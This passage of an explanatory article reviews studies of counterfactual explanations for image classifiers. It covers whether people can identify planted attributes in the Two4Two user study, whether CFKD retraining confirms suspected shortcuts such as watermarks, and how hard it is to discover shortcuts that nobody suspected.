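For each attribute a, cₐ is its correlation with smiling in the dataset's labels, and cₐᴹ is the correlation between changes in a and changes in smiling across the counterfactuals from method M. A lower total is better. DiME and an earlier method called DiVE had almost equal Correlation Differences, at 2.30 and 2.36, although DiME changed fewer attributes per image on average (3.72, compared with 4.63).

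This measure has a drawback for an auditor because it compares counterfactuals with the data instead of with the classifier. A generator that added lipstick along with smiles, because the two are correlated in the photographs, would score well even if the classifier ignored lipstick.

### Can people find the planted attributes?

The tests above use software to read the counterfactuals. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could use counterfactuals to work out what a classifier had learned. They created Two4Two, which generates images of two imaginary animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is shifted inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. In a narrow range of positions between the two, the legs don't show which animal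 it is.

The researchers planted two associations:

- **Colour:** where the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour gave the classifier extra information.
- **Block shape:** animals that were clearly Peekies mostly had cubic blocks, and clear Stretchies had rounder ones. Shape was random where the legs were ambiguous, so it added nothing that the legs didn't already show.

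The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

The software can redraw an image with only one attribute changed, so the researchers could directly measure how much the classifier relies on that attribute. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in score changes that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains.

| Attribute changed | Decisions that changed | Median change in log-odds | R² |
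|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The classifier had learned both planted associations, and it relied more on colour than on shape. Changing the background also altered some decisions, but in no consistent direction, so Sixt and colleagues counted the background as irrelevant. This is a reasonable test for a learned association, although fitting a straight line would miss a regular effect that rises and then falls.

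The classifier was an invertible neural network, meaning that the computation can also run backwards. It turns an image x into a list of features z = φ(x) and scores it as w·z + b. Adding αw to the features raises the score by α‖w‖², and running the network backwards gives the counterfactual image:

x′ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

This method needs no separate generator that could introduce its own correlations.

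In the main study, Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people with academic degrees and assigned 80 to each of three explanations. One group saw rows of counterfactuals in which an animal gradually changed from one class to the other. Another saw a grid of 50 images, sorted into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. The last group saw images with highlighted regions representing concepts found automatically inside the network. After watching training videos, participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. The table shows how often the remaining participants were right.

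| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactuals | Grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid, which anyone can make by running the classifier on ordinary images and sorting the results. They helped people identify leg position and colour, but people who saw them were more likely to think that the background mattered. These three differences were statistically significant, though the researchers had not planned the comparisons for individual attributes. The concept explanations were worse than guessing.

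The written answers help explain the errors about the background. Of the people who saw counterfactuals, 29 noticed no change in the background and called it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. Sixt and colleagues measured the changes with a separate network and found that the background did change, but only by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour, 0.624 for block shape and 0.662 for leg position. This slight change misled people even though the classifier's own network made the counterfactuals. Block shape also changed more than colour, although colour had the larger effect on the classifier, so the size of a visible change is a poor guide to its importance.

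Many participants also expected a relevant attribute to match the class in every image. Some saw both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies and decided that colour could not matter. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour association, whichever explanation they saw. Reviewers should therefore be told that an association can be real without holding in every case.

Ulrike Kuhl, André Artelt and Barbara Hammer studied a different kind of learning with Alien Zoo, a web game in which players choose plants to feed a group of aliens and a model determines how well the group grows. In their first study, players who received counterfactuals describing what feed would have given a better result did better than players who received no explanations. In a later study, players learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from ones restricted to plausible inputs. These results show that counterfactuals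 can help people get better outcomes from an unfamiliar model. They are less informative about audits, because a player can improve by following the suggestions without working out which attributes the model uses.

### Retraining as confirmation

Researchers can also check an inference by repairing the classifier. Suppose counterfactuals suggest that a smile classifier relies on a watermark. If training it to ignore the watermark improves its accuracy on photographs where watermarks and smiles are unrelated, this supports the inference.

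Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, present a method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, or CFKD. "Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues. The method has three steps:

1. **Generate.** The software makes counterfactuals for the classifier's training images. To turn "not smiling" into "smiling", it may strengthen the watermark and leave the mouth unchanged.
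2. **Check.** A teacher decides whether the person in the new picture is really smiling. The teacher can be a human, but most of the experiments use another classifier, trained on data without the planted correlation.
3. **Retrain.** Pictures whose true class has not changed go into the training set with their original label. The classifier then learns from unsmiling faces with strong watermarks.

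The teacher doesn't need to know what the shortcut is. After retraining, the smile classifier's counterfactuals changed the facial expression instead of the watermark.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested CFKD on five tasks. For four of them, the researchers built datasets of 1,000 images in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut predicted the label correctly in 98% of images of both classes. In the asymmetric version, one value of the shortcut appeared in 98% of one class and half of the other. The table shows the average test accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut value, and the accuracy on the worst combination. A classifier that used only the shortcut would average about 50% in the symmetric version.

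| Task and shortcut | Version | Average before | Average after | Worst before | Worst after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | Symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| | Asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 12.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling; watermark | Symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 7.3% | 51.2% |
| | Asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 1.0% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair; sex | Symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 38.2% | 52.1% |
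| | Asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 40.6% | 67.9% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | Symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 9.2% | 45.9% |
| | Asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 42.1% | 36.2% |
| Follicle stage; follicle size | Natural | 72.5% | 83.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% |

The follicle images come from rat ovaries, where follicle size and stage are naturally correlated. Growing follicles tend to be larger, but biologists determine the stage from the layers of cells.

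Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, who wrote the study, also worked on the 2025 paper, and five of the study's nine averages after repair are identical to that paper's. The study is therefore not an independent replication of CFKD, despite its title. For the follicles before repair, the 2025 paper gives 65.9% and the 2026 study gives 72.5%, so the improvement to 83.9% is either 18.0 or 11.4 percentage points.

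Better accuracy shows that retraining corrected something, but not necessarily the suspected shortcut, because the teacher also supplies new information about the true classes, which could help in other ways. When Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher's judgements with random ones, a classifier of the squares did no better than chance, which shows that the judgements matter. However, CFKD also improved classifiers trained without any planted correlation, and they suggest that it was removing the effect of other, unknown confounders.

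In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) report similar gains on datasets where one class was rare and they had planted no shortcut. On a dataset of 100 smiling faces and 1,000 others, CFKD raised a smile classifier's F1 score from 77.6% to 89.6%. (F1 combines the share of smiles that the classifier finds with the share of its "smiling" answers that are correct.) An auditor who believed the classifier relied on a watermark could easily have mistaken such an improvement for confirmation.

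Accuracy on particular groups is more specific evidence than average accuracy. If a smile classifier relies on the watermark, it should do badly on smiling faces without one and unsmiling faces with one, and a repair should improve accuracy most on those faces. On the asymmetric watermark data, accuracy in the worst group rose from 1.0% to 84.4%, which is therefore much stronger support than the rise in the average.

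A failed repair is only weak evidence that a classifier didn't use a shortcut. The asymmetric tissue classifier relied on the colour cast, yet CFKD did not improve its average accuracy and slightly lowered its accuracy on the worst group. The outcome also depends on how the counterfactuals are generated. On the symmetric tissue data, Bender and colleagues obtained 78.7% accuracy with their own method, SCE, but accuracy stayed at 55.3% with ACE and fell to 48.4% with DiME. An auditor using ACE or DiME might have abandoned a correct inference.

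Xing and colleagues' repair experiment shows why the test should use real images. They used RadCF to switch the view in X-rays and added the resulting images to the training data. At the highest planted correlation, this reduced the share of decisions that changed with the view from 59% to 12%. Adding copies of X-rays with rare combinations of view and effusion reduced it only to 47%. The team used separate versions of RadCF for training and testing, so that a classifier could not score well by learning one version's quirks. But on real images, the switched X-rays raised AUC only from 0.70 to 0.71, while the copies raised it to 0.73. The classifiers became less sensitive to RadCF's changes of view, but the experiment gives little evidence that they became better at detecting effusions in real patients.

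### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

In most of these tests, the researchers had already named the attribute. Xing and colleagues chose to switch the view, Kumar and colleagues trained a detector for the dot, and Sixt and colleagues gave their participants a list of five attributes. The results therefore show how well counterfactuals can confirm a suspicion, but give much less evidence about whether an auditor would notice a shortcut she had no reason to suspect.

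Adebayo and colleagues studied this problem for three other kinds of explanation: heat maps, scores for how strongly a classifier responds to a named concept, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To simulate an engineer who doesn't know about the mark, they compared explanations of ordinary images from faulty and normal classifiers. None of the methods reliably revealed the fault. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a classifier relied on a mark it didn't use.

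They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped people detect the fault unless the researchers had told them about possible shortcuts. Even then, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible marks.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, which have one clear advantage over heat maps here. A heat map can highlight a hospital tag only if the image contains one, but a counterfactual search can add a tag to an image that has none. This helps only if the generator can draw the tag and a reviewer notices it. A blurred background would be harder to detect, because many generators blur their pictures anyway and a reviewer might dismiss the blur as an artifact.

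CFKD comes closer to a test of discovery, since nobody specifies which attribute the software should change. However, the teacher only indicates whether the true class has changed, so someone still has to look at the pictures to identify the shortcut.

Datasets with planted associations can also contain unintended ones. In the 2026 study, Delzer and Bender grouped heat maps to find which images a classifier handled in similar ways. In the tissue data, the groups sometimes reflected a black bar that appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In the blond-hair data, they often reflected the background colour instead of the person's sex. If a counterfactual changed the background, a test that checked only for the planted attribute would count this as an error, even if the classifier did use the background.

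Such coincidences are likely when one class has few examples. Hackstein and Bender consider an irrelevant yes-or-no attribute that is present in half of all images. The probability that it has the same value in all n examples of a class is 2^(1−n). With ten examples, this is 1 in 512, so among 1,000 independent attributes of this kind, about two would have the same value in all ten examples by chance. Examples of the other class can show that such a pattern is a coincidence, but not if the attribute is rare in that class.

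A stronger test of discovery would keep the planted attribute secret from the investigators and include classifiers with no planted association. Reviewers would describe the changes in their own words, as the dermatologists did in the skin cancer audit. The researchers would check any unexpected attribute directly before counting it as an error. None of the studies described here did all of this.
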